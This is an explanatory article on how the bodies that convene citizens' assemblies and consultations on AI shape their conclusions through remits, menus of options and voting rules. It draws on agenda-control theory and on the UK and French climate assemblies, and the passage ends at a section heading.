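# How conveners shape the conclusions of citizens' assemblies and public consultations on AI

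## Who convenes public deliberations on AI, and what they decide

In public deliberation on artificial intelligence (AI), ordinary people learn about AI, discuss it and judge how a government, company or other body should use or regulate it. This usually happens in a mini-public, a group picked by lot to resemble the wider population. Its members hear evidence, discuss it in small groups and then vote or write recommendations. The political scientist Robert Dahl described the idea in 1989 under the name "minipopulus". Public bodies have since used mini-publics on electoral reform, health, town planning and climate policy, and in the last few years on AI.

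Every public deliberation on AI has a convener, meaning the party or parties that start, pay for, design or run it. Before the participants arrive, the convener has already made many decisions, including what question they will consider, who will speak to them and how they will vote. Critics see this as the method's weak point, but someone has to make these decisions before participants can deliberate usefully. Some of the convener's choices influence the result more than others, and how much each one does is an empirical question.

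### The formats

Conveners choose from several established formats, and the format determines what kind of answer they can get. The typical sizes and lengths given for the mini-publics in this table come from *Forms of Mini-publics* (Escobar and Elstub, 2017), a guide for practitioners.

| Format | Who takes part | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' jury | 12–26 people, by lot | 2–5 days of evidence and discussion on one issue | A collective verdict |
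| Consensus conference | 10–25 people, by lot from among volunteers | 7–8 days: preparatory weekends, then questioning of experts whom the panel picks from a list | A joint report |
| Citizens' assembly | 100–160 people, by lot from among volunteers | 20–30 days of learning, public hearings and discussion | Detailed recommendations, usually after a vote |
| Deliberative poll | 100–500 people, by lot | A questionnaire, balanced briefings, 2–3 days of small-group talk and expert sessions, then a second questionnaire | Survey answers from before and after, with no joint text |
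| Open consultation | Anyone who chooses to answer | Published questions, with no organised discussion | Written answers, which the convener's staff summarise |

An open consultation collects the views people hold at the time, mostly from those who already care about the topic. A mini-public is meant to find the views people reach after they have had information and time to reflect, according to *Deliberative Mini-Publics* (Farrell, Curato and colleagues, 2019). Choosing participants by lot reduces the bias towards people who already care but does not remove it, because people can refuse the invitation. When a German national assembly on food policy invited people at random, 71.5 per cent of those who applied had a degree, against 26.3 per cent of the population, according to the *FAQ* of Mehr Demokratie, a German association that campaigns for citizens' assemblies. The organisers then filled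 quotas for characteristics including education, age and gender. Some organisers also set quotas for opinions on the topic. Either way, the convener chooses which characteristics to balance.

Specialists disagree about whether a deliberative poll is a mini-public. Escobar and Elstub count it as one. Farrell and colleagues hold that a mini-public must produce a recommendation and do more than survey its members, which would seem to rule the poll out. The distinction matters because participants in a deliberative poll answer questions that somebody else has written and write none of the result themselves.

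The names are also used loosely in practice. Snohomish County in the US state of Washington held a "civic assembly" on AI with 40 residents over three weekends. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) describes an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland that also had 40 members. Both were closer in size to a large citizens' jury than to the Canadian assemblies on electoral reform that made the format famous. *Citizens' assemblies* (Elstub and Khoban, 2023), a critical review, notes that assemblies, which are larger, generally give their members less control over the process than juries and consensus conferences do.

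### Who does what

"Convener" can mean the commissioner, who orders the exercise and receives its results, or the organiser, who designs and runs it. In Snohomish County, the commissioner was the county government. It took up the question after a radio station reported that some local governments in the state were already using AI without clear policies, according to *Assembling in the Age of AI*, by the US think tank New America. The EPFL AI Center, part of the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, organised its assembly with a University of Geneva research group and a body called Demoscan.

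Two further roles rank below these. A facilitator, which some studies call a moderator, runs the small-group discussion. An advisory committee of outside people checks the briefing material and helps choose the experts. In the forums on generative AI commissioned by Meta, the owner of Facebook, software from Stanford University managed the small groups and an advisory group vetted the briefing papers.

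In theory these roles check one another, but one institution can hold several. At the University of Edinburgh, GAIL, the university's generative AI laboratory, commissioned the report on a day-long assembly about AI, the university published it, and one of its professors designed the event. An advisory committee is supposed to correct for this. In Danish consensus conferences and American citizens' juries, the committee selects the citizens, draws up the list of experts, develops the information packs and picks the facilitators. Escobar and Elstub call it the guarantor of impartiality, but that depends on who is appointed to it, and the convener normally makes the appointments. Farrell and colleagues ask who manages the managers, and suggest a steering group of participants who can comment while the process is still running.

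### The chain of decisions

Conveners make these decisions in a rough order, and the early ones constrain the later ones. Elstub and Khoban argue that the remit, the question or task that a mini-public formally receives, creates a path dependency that determines most of what follows.

The government, parliament or company that commissions a deliberation normally chooses the topic before the remit is set and participants are recruited, so participants have no say in it. Most exceptions are standing bodies. In the German-speaking community of Belgium, a committee of people drawn by lot chooses the topics for a permanent citizens' dialogue. In Aachen, Germany, residents suggest topics, a secretariat turns the suggestions into workable questions, and residents then choose among them in an online survey. In Lüneburg, the city council makes the final decision on the topic. Constance, Gdansk and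 the Austrian state of Vorarlberg allow residents to call for an assembly by petition.

The commissioner usually writes the remit as well. Mehr Demokratie argues for a narrow remit because a more concrete question leads to clearer recommendations and a better chance that a council will act on them. A panel that meets for two weekends on a small budget cannot do much with a topic as broad as "the future of our neighbourhood". But a narrow remit shows only what people think about the commissioner's question, not whether they would have asked it themselves. Some organisers share the decision with participants. For an assembly on the Rhineland coal-mining region, a group of eight assembly members and eight representatives of the state government sets the questions. The German food assembly was given its topic but could chothe three sub-topics it considered most important.

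The remit comes with a frame, a description of the issue that makes some considerations prominent and others hard to see. Whoever drafts the question, the invitation letter or the opening talk, whether commissioner or organiser, can set the frame. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI "to consider how the country should deal with this transformation", as its vice-chair put it in Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That wording takes the transformation as given and leaves the response open. Participants can object to a frame during discussion if they notice it. Talking to outsiders helps them notice, and the classic assemblies sent their members home to hold public hearings for reasons like this.

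The format of a deliberation matters most for the menu, the list of proposals on which participants vote. In a deliberative poll, the organiser writes the menu, perhaps with oversight from the commissioner and an advisory committee, and participants rate the proposals. Members of a jury or an assembly generally draft their own proposals, or at least amend them. Vienna uses a third arrangement, in which residents submit ideas for local climate action and juries drawn by lot choose the best.

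The organiser also selects the briefing papers and the experts, ideally with oversight from the advisory committee. Participants in a Danish consensus conference choose their experts from a list the committee compiles. The newDemocracy Foundation, an Australian research organisation, lets participants name their own experts. Elstub and Khoban cite research in which information changes the opinions of mini-public members more than anything else does, especially early on, when they learn the most.

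Facilitators work for the organiser. Farrell and colleagues recommend a trained one at every table of seven or eight, to give each member an equal chance to speak, and suggest that participants write their own rules of discussion if time allows. In German planning cells, a format in which several groups work on the same issue in parallel, the small groups have no facilitator, so that none can sway them. If all the cells arrive at similar proposals, the organisers take this as a sign that the result is sound. Comparing cells guards against the quirks of a single group, but it cannot reveal a slanted briefing, since every cell gets the same one.

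The organiser also generally sets the voting rule, which may be a show of hands, a secret ballot, or a common statement that records points of disagreement. The threshold for support can determine which proposals are adopted. The mayor of Gdansk, for example, has promised to carry out any assembly recommendation with more than 80 per cent support, so even a proposal with 75 per cent falls outside the promise.

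Either the participants or a secretariat writes the final report. Farrell and colleagues warn that when a secretariat writes it, members need enough scope to correct the draft. In planning cells, the conveners combine the results of all the groups and a selection of the citizens approves the text. In nearly every case, the commissioner is then free to adopt the recommendations it likes and leave the rest.

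### Agenda-setting power

Political scientists described this kind of control long before anyone held an assembly on AI. In his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, Schattschneider (1957) argued that the main struggle in politics is over which conflict to have. A modern society contains billions of potential conflicts, but few become public issues, and big ones crowd out small ones. Whoever chooses the conflict therefore has a large influence on who wins, so "the definition of alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". On this view, procedures are never neutral. He compared them to the rules of football, which permit some kinds of violence and punish others, and noted that one of the surest ways to check a conflict is to provide no arena for it. A panel that a city asks how it should use AI is a good place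 to argue about accuracy or privacy, but a poor place to argue that the city should buy no AI at all.

Agenda-setting power is the power to decide which issues and options people consider, and how those are described, before anyone votes. In a well-known study of New Haven, Dahl had looked for power by examining whose preferences won on disputed issues. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) argued that this method catches only one of the "two faces" of power. It misses nondecision-making, the practice of confining decisions to issues that are safe for those in charge. Voting records cannot reveal this practice because the unsafe issues never reach a vote. Similarly, if a mini-public passes 35 proposals and rejects 15, the tally is good evidence of what members thought of those 50 proposals, but not of what they thought about any proposal that the remit excluded.

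Bachrach and Baratz would hardly have called conveners' effect on a panel's conclusions "power" in their strict sense. By their definition, A has power over B when the two want different things and B gives way for fear of a sanction, and conveners do not threaten their panels. Their concept of influence, where A changes what B does without any threat, fits better. Manipulation differs from influence in that A disguises the nature and source of the demand, so that B, if the manipulation works, does not know that anyone has demanded anything. Bias is a tendency in the process, whether or not anyone planned or concealed it, to favour some conclusions in a way that would recur with a fresh set of participants.

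When a city asks a panel for rules on the use of chatbots in its offices, the question influences the result, since the panel will produce rules for chatbots and probably nothing on, say, staffing. If all the speakers are officials who already use chatbots and like them, the process is biased, even if the organiser simply invited people it knew. The city is manipulating the panel if it has already signed a contract and hides this to get the panel's approval.

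Elstub and Khoban report the charge that assemblies are "manipulated spaces", which covers the commissioner's control of the agenda and the organiser's control of the evidence. By the concealment test, much of this is influence rather than manipulation, because people can see who wrote a published remit. Elstub and Khoban accept that some control is benign, such as quotas that keep a panel diverse or facilitation that stops the loudest member taking over. Their harder cases are those where officials set the remit strategically to advance their own interests. Intent is difficult to observe, but Bachrach and Baratz thought the difficulty overrated, since courts routinely infer intent from conduct. Openness also has limits, because people can know who wrote a question and still not see what it leaves out.

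### Four kinds of convener and their interests

Which of these worries applies depends partly on who convenes the deliberation. Cost limits who can convene one. Escobar and Elstub put the cost of a citizens' jury at £10,000 to £30,000 and of a deliberative poll at about £200,000, and two nationwide German assemblies cost 1.4 and 1.8 million euros. The conveners of deliberations on AI have been governments, companies, universities and campaign groups.

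A government may want useful advice or political cover. Farrell and colleagues say one might expect a government to set up a mini-public to pursue its own political agenda, so they want the organisers kept at arm's length. Snohomish County was in a delicate position because it was asking about its own use of AI. Its assembly put in more than 1,000 hours of collective work and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, but those totals don't show whether the county wanted advice or cover. The subject matter is better evidence and counts in the county's favour, because members considered bias, accuracy, transparency and the environmental footprint of data centres as well as the gains in efficiency.

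A company that convenes a deliberation has a product to sell, so it may want rules that its users will accept. It may also want to show regulators that it has consulted the public. It owns the results, and usually nobody can compel it to follow them. The most likely source of distortion is the choice of question, since a company has good reason to ask how its product should behave but little reason to ask whether to release it.

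Universities are often the closest thing to a neutral convener, but they have interests of their own. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* gives the centre's mission as independent scientific knowledge, informed citizens and evidence-based debate, but a technical university also builds AI and raises money for it. Scholars of deliberation, likewise, have a stake in deliberation. The Edinburgh event brought together 99 people from government, the health service and other bodies, chosen as stakeholders and not by lot. Its designer was Oliver Escobar, co-author of the guide to mini-publics, and a key recommendation to the UK government was a standing citizens' assembly on AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. Both facts matter when judging the recommendation, but they do not prove steering. A specialist in assemblies is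 the obvious person to hire for one, and participants who have enjoyed a day of serious discussion may well ask for more.

Campaign groups tend to be the most open about what they want. The Citizens' Track on AI, with the advocacy organisation Connected by Data as its interim secretariat, aims to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation at the centre of international AI governance, and in September 2026 it was designing such assemblies. Because it promotes the format itself, it benefits when assemblies reach striking conclusions and not when they are inconclusive. To address convener interests, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls for a global assembly independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments, though such a body would still need a funder and someone to write its first question.

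## How control of the options changes what a fair vote produces

Even when a panel resembles the population, hears balanced evidence and votes honestly, its result can depend on which options the convener puts in front of it. Economists and political scientists worked out why in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly by studying legislatures and local referendums. Their models leave out bad briefings and pushy facilitators, and assume that voters know what they want but somebody else decides what they vote on.

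### One proposal against the status quo

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies referendums in which a body such as a school board puts one budget to the voters. The voters can accept it or fall back on the status quo, and nobody can propose a rival budget. Romer and Rosenthal call the body that writes the proposal the agenda setter.

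A simple version of their model can be applied to a panel on AI. Suppose a city asks a panel how strict its AI rules should be, from 0 (no rules) to 10 (the strictest). The current rules are at 2. The panel has nine members, whose preferred levels are 1 through 9, and each member prefers whichever option is closer to their own level. The median member, with four others on either side, wants 5. If members could propose any level, 5 would win, because it beats every alternative in a head-to-head vote.

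The convener instead offers a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal. If the median member prefers a stricter rule to the current one, so does everyone who wants stricter rules than she does, and together they form a majority. She is at 5 and the current rules are at 2, so she will accept any stricter proposal up to 8, which is as far above her position as the current rules are below it. For a median *m* and a status quo *q*, the limit is 2*m* − *q*.

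| Proposal | Prefer it to the current 2 | Prefer the current 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 2 | Passes |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | Passes |
| 8 | 4, plus the median member, who is indifferent | 4 | Passes if she votes yes |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | Fails |

A convener who wants light rules can propose 3 and win, and one who wants strict rules can propose 8, or slightly less to be safe, and also win, both without misleading anyone. The proposal of 3 gets the largest majority in the table, although the same panel would choose 5 over 3 by five votes to three, with one member indifferent. A convener could truthfully announce that 78 per cent of the panel had backed its proposal, and the public would still not know what the panel wanted.

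The worse the fallback is for the median member, the further the convener can move the result from what she wants. If the city had no rules at all, the limit would rise to 10, and the panel would accept anything on the scale. If the current rules stood at 4, the limit would fall to 6. At 5 the convener could get nothing passed, since the median member already has what she wants. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that voters can be better off when a school board may levy some tax without asking them. Rejecting the board's budget then no longer means having no school, so the board can't use that threat to pass an inflated budget.

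In their examples, the law fixes the fallback and the setter cannot change it. Members of an advisory panel on AI are in a weaker position because they often have to rely on the convener to tell them what will happen if they reject a proposal. A city that says "it's these rules or none" can get a wider range of rules approved, whether or not that is true.

The formula 2*m* − *q* holds only if members dislike a rule that is too strict exactly as much as one that is too lax by the same amount. Romer and Rosenthal's model is more general, and its deciding voter is not always the median voter. In their example of three voters and a replacement bridge, the deciding voter changes as the old bridge gets better. They also assume that the setter knows what the voters want. Few conveners know this precisely, though a recruitment questionnaire gives them a fair idea.

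### When the order of votes picks the winner

Options that differ only in strictness can be ordered from least to most strict. When options can't be ordered along a single scale, majority preferences can form a cycle, in which most voters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. The French mathematician Condorcet showed this in the eighteenth century. Suppose 60 members are considering whether a city may use AI to screen benefit claims, and they split into three equal groups.

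| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Ban it | Allow it with audits | Allow it freely |
| 20 | Allow it with audits | Allow it freely | Ban it |
| 20 | Allow it freely | Ban it | Allow it with audits |

Someone who thinks audits cost a lot and catch nothing could well hold the odd-looking ranking in the bottom row. A ban beats audits, audits beat free use, and free use beats a ban, each by 40 votes to 20. If the chair puts the ban against audits and then puts the winner against free use, free use wins. If the chair begins with audits against free use, the ban wins. If the chair begins with free use against the ban, audits win. The option that enters last wins each time, so the person who sets the order picks the result.

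Members can defend themselves by thinking ahead. Supporters of a ban may see that it will lose to free use in the last round, vote for audits in the opening round, and get their second choice instead of their third. This helps less than one might expect. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, modelled a setter who can adapt each proposal to the results of earlier votes, facing voters who foresee all of it. They give an example with four policies, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, of which the setter likes *w* best and *z* least, and three voters:

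- Voter 1 ranks them *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*.
- Voter 2 ranks them *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*.
- Voter 3 ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*.

The group starts at *z*. The setter proposes *y*, then *x*, then *w*, and each proposal beats the previous option two to one. The group ends at *w*, although all three voters prefer *z*. This happens even if the voters look ahead. With three rounds to go, they can work out that rejecting *y* would eventually lead to *x* and accepting it would lead to *w*. Two of the three prefer *w* to *x*, so they accept *y*. The setter needs enough rounds and a fixed deadline to do this. Ali and colleagues cite work in which the setter loses much of this power when talks can go on indefinitely, but citizens' assemblies have a fixed last day.

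When options differ along two or more dimensions, such as strictness and cost, there is almost never one that beats all the others in a majority vote. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that a chain of majority votes can then lead from almost any option to almost any other, including one that everybody likes less than the starting point.

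Theorists have put considerable effort into explaining why the theorem shouldn't be taken literally. A literal reading would make any panel's conclusions worthless. According to Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, the setter would need to know every voter's preferences and be free to hold as many votes as it liked, and voters would have to switch sides for the tiniest gain. In Anglo-American parliamentary practice, the status quo normally comes up last, and a setter bound by that custom can do no better than choose one proposal and offer it as take it or leave it. This is the situation Romer and Rosenthal describe, in which the setter can reach a narrower range of outcomes.

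Feld and colleagues also measured how far a group is from having a clear centre. They draw every line that splits the voters in half and find the smallest circle that touches all the lines. If the circle is small, it is easy to move the group's decision towards the circle's centre, but moving it away takes an impractically long series of votes.

### Adding and removing an issue

An agenda setter who cannot arrange dozens of votes can still change what the vote is about. The political scientist William Riker called this heresthetic, to distinguish it from rhetoric, which changes people's minds. In heresthetic, the agenda setter arranges the situation so that people go along willingly without changing their minds. Riker (1984), in *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, illustrated it with the convention that wrote the US constitution in 1787.

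The delegates had repeatedly voted to let the national legislature choose the president. On 24 August John Rutledge of South Carolina, who favoured that method, moved that the two houses should vote jointly, and his motion passed by seven states to four. In a joint vote the large lower house would outnumber the Senate, where small states had just won equal representation, so the method of choosing presidents now affected the power of small states. The delegates had earlier preferred election by the legislature to a system of electors. Now they preferred the joint ballot to separate ballots, but tied between the joint ballot and electors. They sent the matter to a committee, which proposed the electoral college, and the convention adopted it by nine states to two.

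Riker thought that the legislature would probably have kept the choice if Rutledge had said nothing. If so, Rutledge defeated his own side by adding the issue, which suggests that people who set the options can misjudge the effects of their choices. Riker admitted that his account of the delegates' motives rested partly on guesswork.

A convener can remove an issue just as easily. *An Intellectual Odyssey*, an article on Riker's work, quotes his description of politicians drawing "the set of considered issues" out of a "misty swamp" of things people might discuss. If a city rules staffing out of a discussion of office chatbots, members who would accept chatbots only if nobody lost a job cannot express that view.

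Conveners also decide whether to split issues or bundle them. When members vote on each issue separately, and their view on one does not depend on the other, the result on each is the median position. Bundling gives a setter more control. In the standard spatial model, Ali and colleagues found that a setter almost always has full control when a decision has three or more dimensions, and usually lacks it with one or two. Adding issues already settled in the setter's favour is enough to give the setter full control.

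### What the usual formats leave to the convener

Most public deliberations on AI don't run knockout votes. In a deliberative poll, participants rate each proposal separately, as they did in Meta's forums, and the organiser compares the averages. Because each option has its own score, the results can't form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and no order of votes can eliminate an option early. This rules out nearly all the problems in Condorcet's and McKelvey's examples.

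It does not correct for options that the convener leaves off the menu. Suppose each member of the same nine-member panel scores every option out of 10, taking off a point for each step between the option and their own preferred level. If the menu consists of 2, 3 and 8, the average scores are 6.8, 7.3 and 6.8, and the convener can report that the public's favourite is 3. A rule of 5, which was not on the menu, would have scored 7.8.

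Organisers sometimes let outsiders choose the options. When James Fishkin, the Stanford political scientist who ran the first deliberative polls, and his colleagues held one on reforming American democracy, they asked a group of liberal and conservative political scientists to draft the proposals, according to *Democracy*'s *Can We Deliberate Please*. The mix of views helps prevent a partisan set of options, but it does less to counter assumptions that political scientists share.

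Letting members write the options goes further. Romer and Rosenthal attribute the setter's power to "barriers to entry", meaning that nobody else can put a proposal on the ballot. Once any member can propose 5, a convener who wants 3 has to persuade the members to choose it. Citizens' juries and assemblies offer more of this protection than deliberative polls. But it is partial, because an assembly often ends by voting yes or no on each finished recommendation, a take-it-or-leave-it vote. If staff have softened a draft from 5 to 3, it will still pass, and by a larger margin than the original would have.

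A high threshold limits what a convener can get passed, but it can also block the rule the median member wants. If the nine-member panel needed a three-quarters majority, the strictest rule it could pass would fall from 8 to 4, below the median member's preferred level of 5.

There is also a case for some control by the convener. Romer and Rosenthal point out that open competition between proposals can leave a group with no stable winner, while a controlled agenda always produces a decision. A panel that has two weekends to consider forty draft ideas also needs someone to shorten the list.

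### Deliberation and voting cycles

Discussion may protect a panel against cycles by helping members agree on what they are disagreeing about, even if they do not agree on the answer. Cycles cannot occur if preferences are single-peaked, which means that the options can be placed along one line, such as the strictness scale, so that every member has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction.

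List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether deliberation brings people closer to this pattern. Fishkin, a co-author, was partly testing his own method. The study used nine deliberative polls covering 13 issues. Texas electricity companies had commissioned six of the polls. For each issue, the researchers found the line that fitted the most participants' rankings and recorded the share of rankings that fitted it, before and after deliberation.

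The share rose by 10 percentage points on average. It rose by 14 points on issues that had received little public attention and by 12 on those that had received a moderate amount, but did not rise on the three most prominent issues, such as whether Australia should become a republic. The largest gain, from 52 to 80 per cent, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share tax revenue, where the options ran naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. Participants who knew more by the end moved further towards a common line than those who knew less. Agreement on a first choice fell slightly on average, so participants were not simply converging on one answer.

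Deliberation that brings members' rankings closer to single-peaked makes majority cycles less likely, so it should weaken any control a convener has through the order of votes. That control looks small even before deliberation. On all 13 issues, List and colleagues identified an option that no other could beat in a head-to-head vote, both before and after deliberation. If members vote sincerely, such an option wins under any order of votes, barring ties.

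Even when preferences are single-peaked, as the setter model assumes throughout, the convener in that model can still choose any result from 3 to 8. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) also mentions the suggestion that whoever frames an issue could choose the alternatives to make single-peaked preferences likely, though it calls the suggestion's merits debatable. This possibility does not undermine List and colleagues' result, because participants ranked the same options both times. But the organisers chose those options, and an option missing from both questionnaires could not win.

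### How to detect a convener's influence

Readers can seldom tell from the results alone whether a convener has shaped them. In List and colleagues' data the majority's favourite changed on eight of the 13 issues. In two of the Texas polls it moved from building wind or solar plants to conservation. These changes are good evidence that the events changed opinion but weak evidence of steering, because good information would have moved people too. A control group of similar people who answer both questionnaires without attending rules out that opinion was shifting anyway, but it cannot show whether the briefing was fair or slanted.

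The cleanest way to isolate the effect of a convener's choice is to vary it at random within a single event. Half the small groups get one description of the problem, or one menu of options, and half get another, so any difference larger than chance would produce comes from what the organiser varied. One experiment has done this with moderators. In the New Haven poll, organisers randomised the order of topics, so that half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed revenue sharing first. Preferences on revenue sharing moved towards a common line largely or entirely around the time each half discussed it, which links the change to the discussion rather than the reading beforehand.

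Random assignment requires enough tables, because people at the same table influence one another and so, for many purposes, the unit of analysis is the table rather than the person. An assembly of 40 people at tables of eight has only five units, too few to tell a facilitator's effect from chance. A deliberative poll of several hundred people can support such a test. It would also be easy for the organizers to test the effect of the options offered, by leaving a plausible one, such as a moratorium, off half the questionnaires and checking whether the ranking of the rest changes.

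Running parallel panels tests more of the organisers' choices at once. If two organisers with different interests each recruit a panel and write their own briefing and menu of options, and both panels reach the same conclusion on the same question, the organisers' choices probably did not matter much. If the panels disagree, it is unclear which choice was responsible, and with only two panels the difference may be due to chance. Two panels also cost twice as much as one.

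Romer and Rosenthal proposed testing their model with school budgets in Oregon. A district there needed voters' approval to spend above a legal limit, which started from the district's tax base in 1916 and grew by 6 per cent a year. Some districts therefore had almost nothing to fall back on if voters refused, for reasons outside their current school boards' control. The model implies that those districts should spend more than similar ones with a generous fallback. Cities' existing AI rules also vary in strictness. If panels in cities with weak rules approved stricter proposals than panels with similar opinions in cities with moderate rules, that would suggest that the setter was influencing the result.

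## The question put to the panel, and what it leaves out

Conveners start to limit a panel's options before anyone drafts a list of them, because the remit determines which proposals count as answers. A convener may only want to fit a large subject into a few weekends and get recommendations officials can act on, but limits set for those reasons can shape the result as much as limits set to protect a policy.

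A convener can narrow a subject in four ways. It picks the topic, such as climate change or AI in hospitals. It may set a target or a purpose, which turns a question about whether to do something into a question about how. It may divide the topic into sub-themes and give each to a different group of members. It may exclude some matters, or mark them as the first to drop if time runs short. The published question usually shows the topic and the target, but members may not learn about the exclusions unless somebody asks why a subject never came up.

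The most detailed evidence on these choices comes from two national climate assemblies. Like AI, climate change touches almost every area of policy, so any convener has to leave most of it out.

### Climate Assembly UK

Six select committees of the House of Commons, the groups of MPs that scrutinise government departments, commissioned Climate Assembly UK, the country's first nationwide citizens' assembly. The committees asked it how the country should meet "its target of net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050". The target and its date were already law, so the members' job was only to choose how to meet them.

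*The Scope of Climate Assemblies* (Elstub, Carrick and colleagues, 2021) describes how the committees narrowed the task further by giving Involve, the public participation organisation that ran the assembly, a list of topics and priorities. Involve had to give proper attention to travel, the home, and a third subject that combined shopping, land use, food and farming. If time ran short, it could drop freight transport, green investment, direct emissions from industry, and emissions from goods and services that the UK imports. The committees chose these priorities according to their own interests, and none of this appeared in the question.

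The assembly's 108 members met over six weekends between January and May 2020, the last three online because of the pandemic. The original plan was four weekends, on a budget of £560,000. Even with the shortened list, the organisers did not think every member could cover every topic. For most of the second weekend and all of the third, they split the members at random into three topic groups, each with roughly the same mix of people as the whole assembly. Members could not change groups. They got short presentations on the other groups' work, and on some recommendations only the group that had studied the topic voted.

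Elstub and colleagues had unusually good access. Ninety-nine members agreed to fill in surveys at the start and end of each weekend, and 21 of the 48 expert witnesses answered a separate survey four months after the assembly ended. The researchers interviewed 28 members and 16 MPs, parliamentary staff and civil servants. One researcher watched every in-person weekend and listened to recordings of the online ones. Parliament helped fund the study, which if anything makes its criticism of Parliament's committees easier to believe.

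They concluded that the broad remit, and splitting the members to cope with it, had harmed learning, endorsement and impact. The survey supports some of these conclusions better than others. The table combines the two most positive of the five possible answers.

| Share of members who said they | After weekend 1 | After weekend 3 | Online weekends |
|---|---|---|---|
| had learnt a lot from the speakers | 94.5% | 89.6% | not reported |
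| agreed with the principles or decisions | 82.0% | 73.3% | not reported |
| had influenced the principles or decisions | 76.7% | 29.2% | 32.6% |

The fall in learning was statistically significant but small, and people who start with no knowledge of a subject usually learn most at the beginning, whatever the scope. The interviews are better evidence of overload. Members described exhaustion and people ending the day confused, and witnesses doubted they could explain their subjects in the time they had. Some members asked why nobody had covered freight. The researchers noticed that the lead facilitators often blamed lack of time when members raised such gaps. Lack of time was part of the reason, but the committees had also listed freight as a topic to drop.

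Members' sense of influence collapsed after the split and barely recovered when they all worked together again online, so the split can't be the whole explanation. Members had also arrived for the third weekend to find that the expert leads had written "future scenarios" for them to vote on. The shopping group, for instance, had three, which stressed efficiency, repairing and sharing, or using less. One member refused to take part in the first vote, saying "I didn't own what was being asked of me".

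The survey is weak evidence about endorsement, because the drop in agreement was small enough to be chance. But in their comments, many members regretted missing the other topics, and one man objected that the public would read that the assembly supported decisions about homes and farming, though he had heard no evidence on them. The groups working on travel and on shopping also made their recommendations without knowing what the others were deciding.

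The split also reduced the recommendations' weight in government. A civil servant who had to brief ministers called it "probably the most problematic thing", because only 36 or 37 people had voted on some proposals. Another thought the government might well ignore something that 17 people out of 30 had backed. The assembly produced 50 recommendations, which made it harder to hold anyone to account for ignoring a particular one. These interviews took place within months of the report, so they record what officials expected, not what became of each recommendation. Still, the committees seem to have weakened their own assembly by insisting that it cover all their interests, which is hard to see as a plan to get a particular answer.

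Members did add to the agenda. The organisers put up a board where they could log missing issues, and the sessions on recovery from the pandemic and on the path to net zero came from members' suggestions.

### The French Citizens' Convention for Climate

The French convention of 2019–20 also had a fixed target and a very wide subject. President Macron announced it after the protests of the Yellow Vests, who had objected to a planned rise in the carbon tax, among other things. In a letter, the Prime Minister asked 150 people chosen by lot for measures that would cut emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". The members were to draft the measures themselves, in a form ready to become law, and the President promised to pass them on "without filter" to a referendum, the government or parliament. The convention lasted nine months and cost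 €6.7 million.

Thirty social scientists observed the French Citizens' Convention for Climate and surveyed its members. *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) reports that several groups steered the convention, the most important being a governance committee. The Prime Minister had nominated its two co-chairs, both from think tanks, and they appointed 13 others from think tanks, unions, business and universities. Two seats rotated among the convention's members. The committee divided the work into housing, production and labour, transport, food, and consumption. All five themes concern energy demand, and the convention largely did not discuss energy supply, including the role of nuclear power in generating electricity.

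Members then changed the agenda themselves. In the first session, 72 of the 136 who answered a survey supported a higher carbon tax, and at the start of the second, many still supported it if the revenue paid for climate measures. During that session economists came to present the arguments for and against, and a few members interrupted to say that they were not there to make up for the government's failings on the tax. Nobody raised it again. In the last session, 57 per cent of those voting backed a five-year moratorium on even discussing an increase, and 28 per cent opposed it. Giraudet and colleagues treat the episode as evidence of the members' independence, and it does show independence from the governance committee. But a vocal few closed the subject when about half of those surveyed had started out in favour of the tax, so taking agenda-setting power away from a convener does not ensure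 that a majority of the members gets it.

Members also went beyond the remit, proposing a crime of ecocide and two changes to the constitution. Prominent figures in the governance committee and among the guarantors, whose job was to protect the impartiality of the process, encouraged members to ask for referendums. Between 60 and 80 per cent of members voted against putting their technical measures to a referendum.

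Some of the other steering was less visible. Giraudet and colleagues saw experts push certain measures too hard and discard others, and saw a co-chair of the governance committee intervene as an expert. Organisers explained the voting rules only hours before the final votes. Members voted on 44 blocks of up to 13 measures each, so anyone who disliked one measure had to accept it or reject the whole block. They approved 43, nearly all by 85 per cent or more. Such bundling is a known risk in formal models of agenda control, and it makes the approval figures a poor guide to support for any single measure. Each member had helped to draft only about a fifth of the measures, and trust between the groups probably raised the figures as well.

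The target constrained the members less than one might expect, because nobody had worked out whether the measures together would cut emissions by 40 per cent. Members received only rough ratings of low, medium or high impact, a few days before they voted. The government later estimated that its bill based on the proposals would achieve between half and two-thirds of the cut.

Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the steering was significant but left members with their agency, creativity and freedom of choice. Part of their evidence is a survey in the last session, in which 27 of 63 respondents said that external experts had proposed measures the members hadn't thought of. Sixteen said this of the legal and technical advisers, and seven said it of the governance committee. These figures suggest that members saw most of the ideas as their own. But fewer than half the members answered, and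 a survey about who proposed measures can't detect the influence of leaving a subject out, as the committee's five themes did with energy supply.

### Narrow remits against open ones

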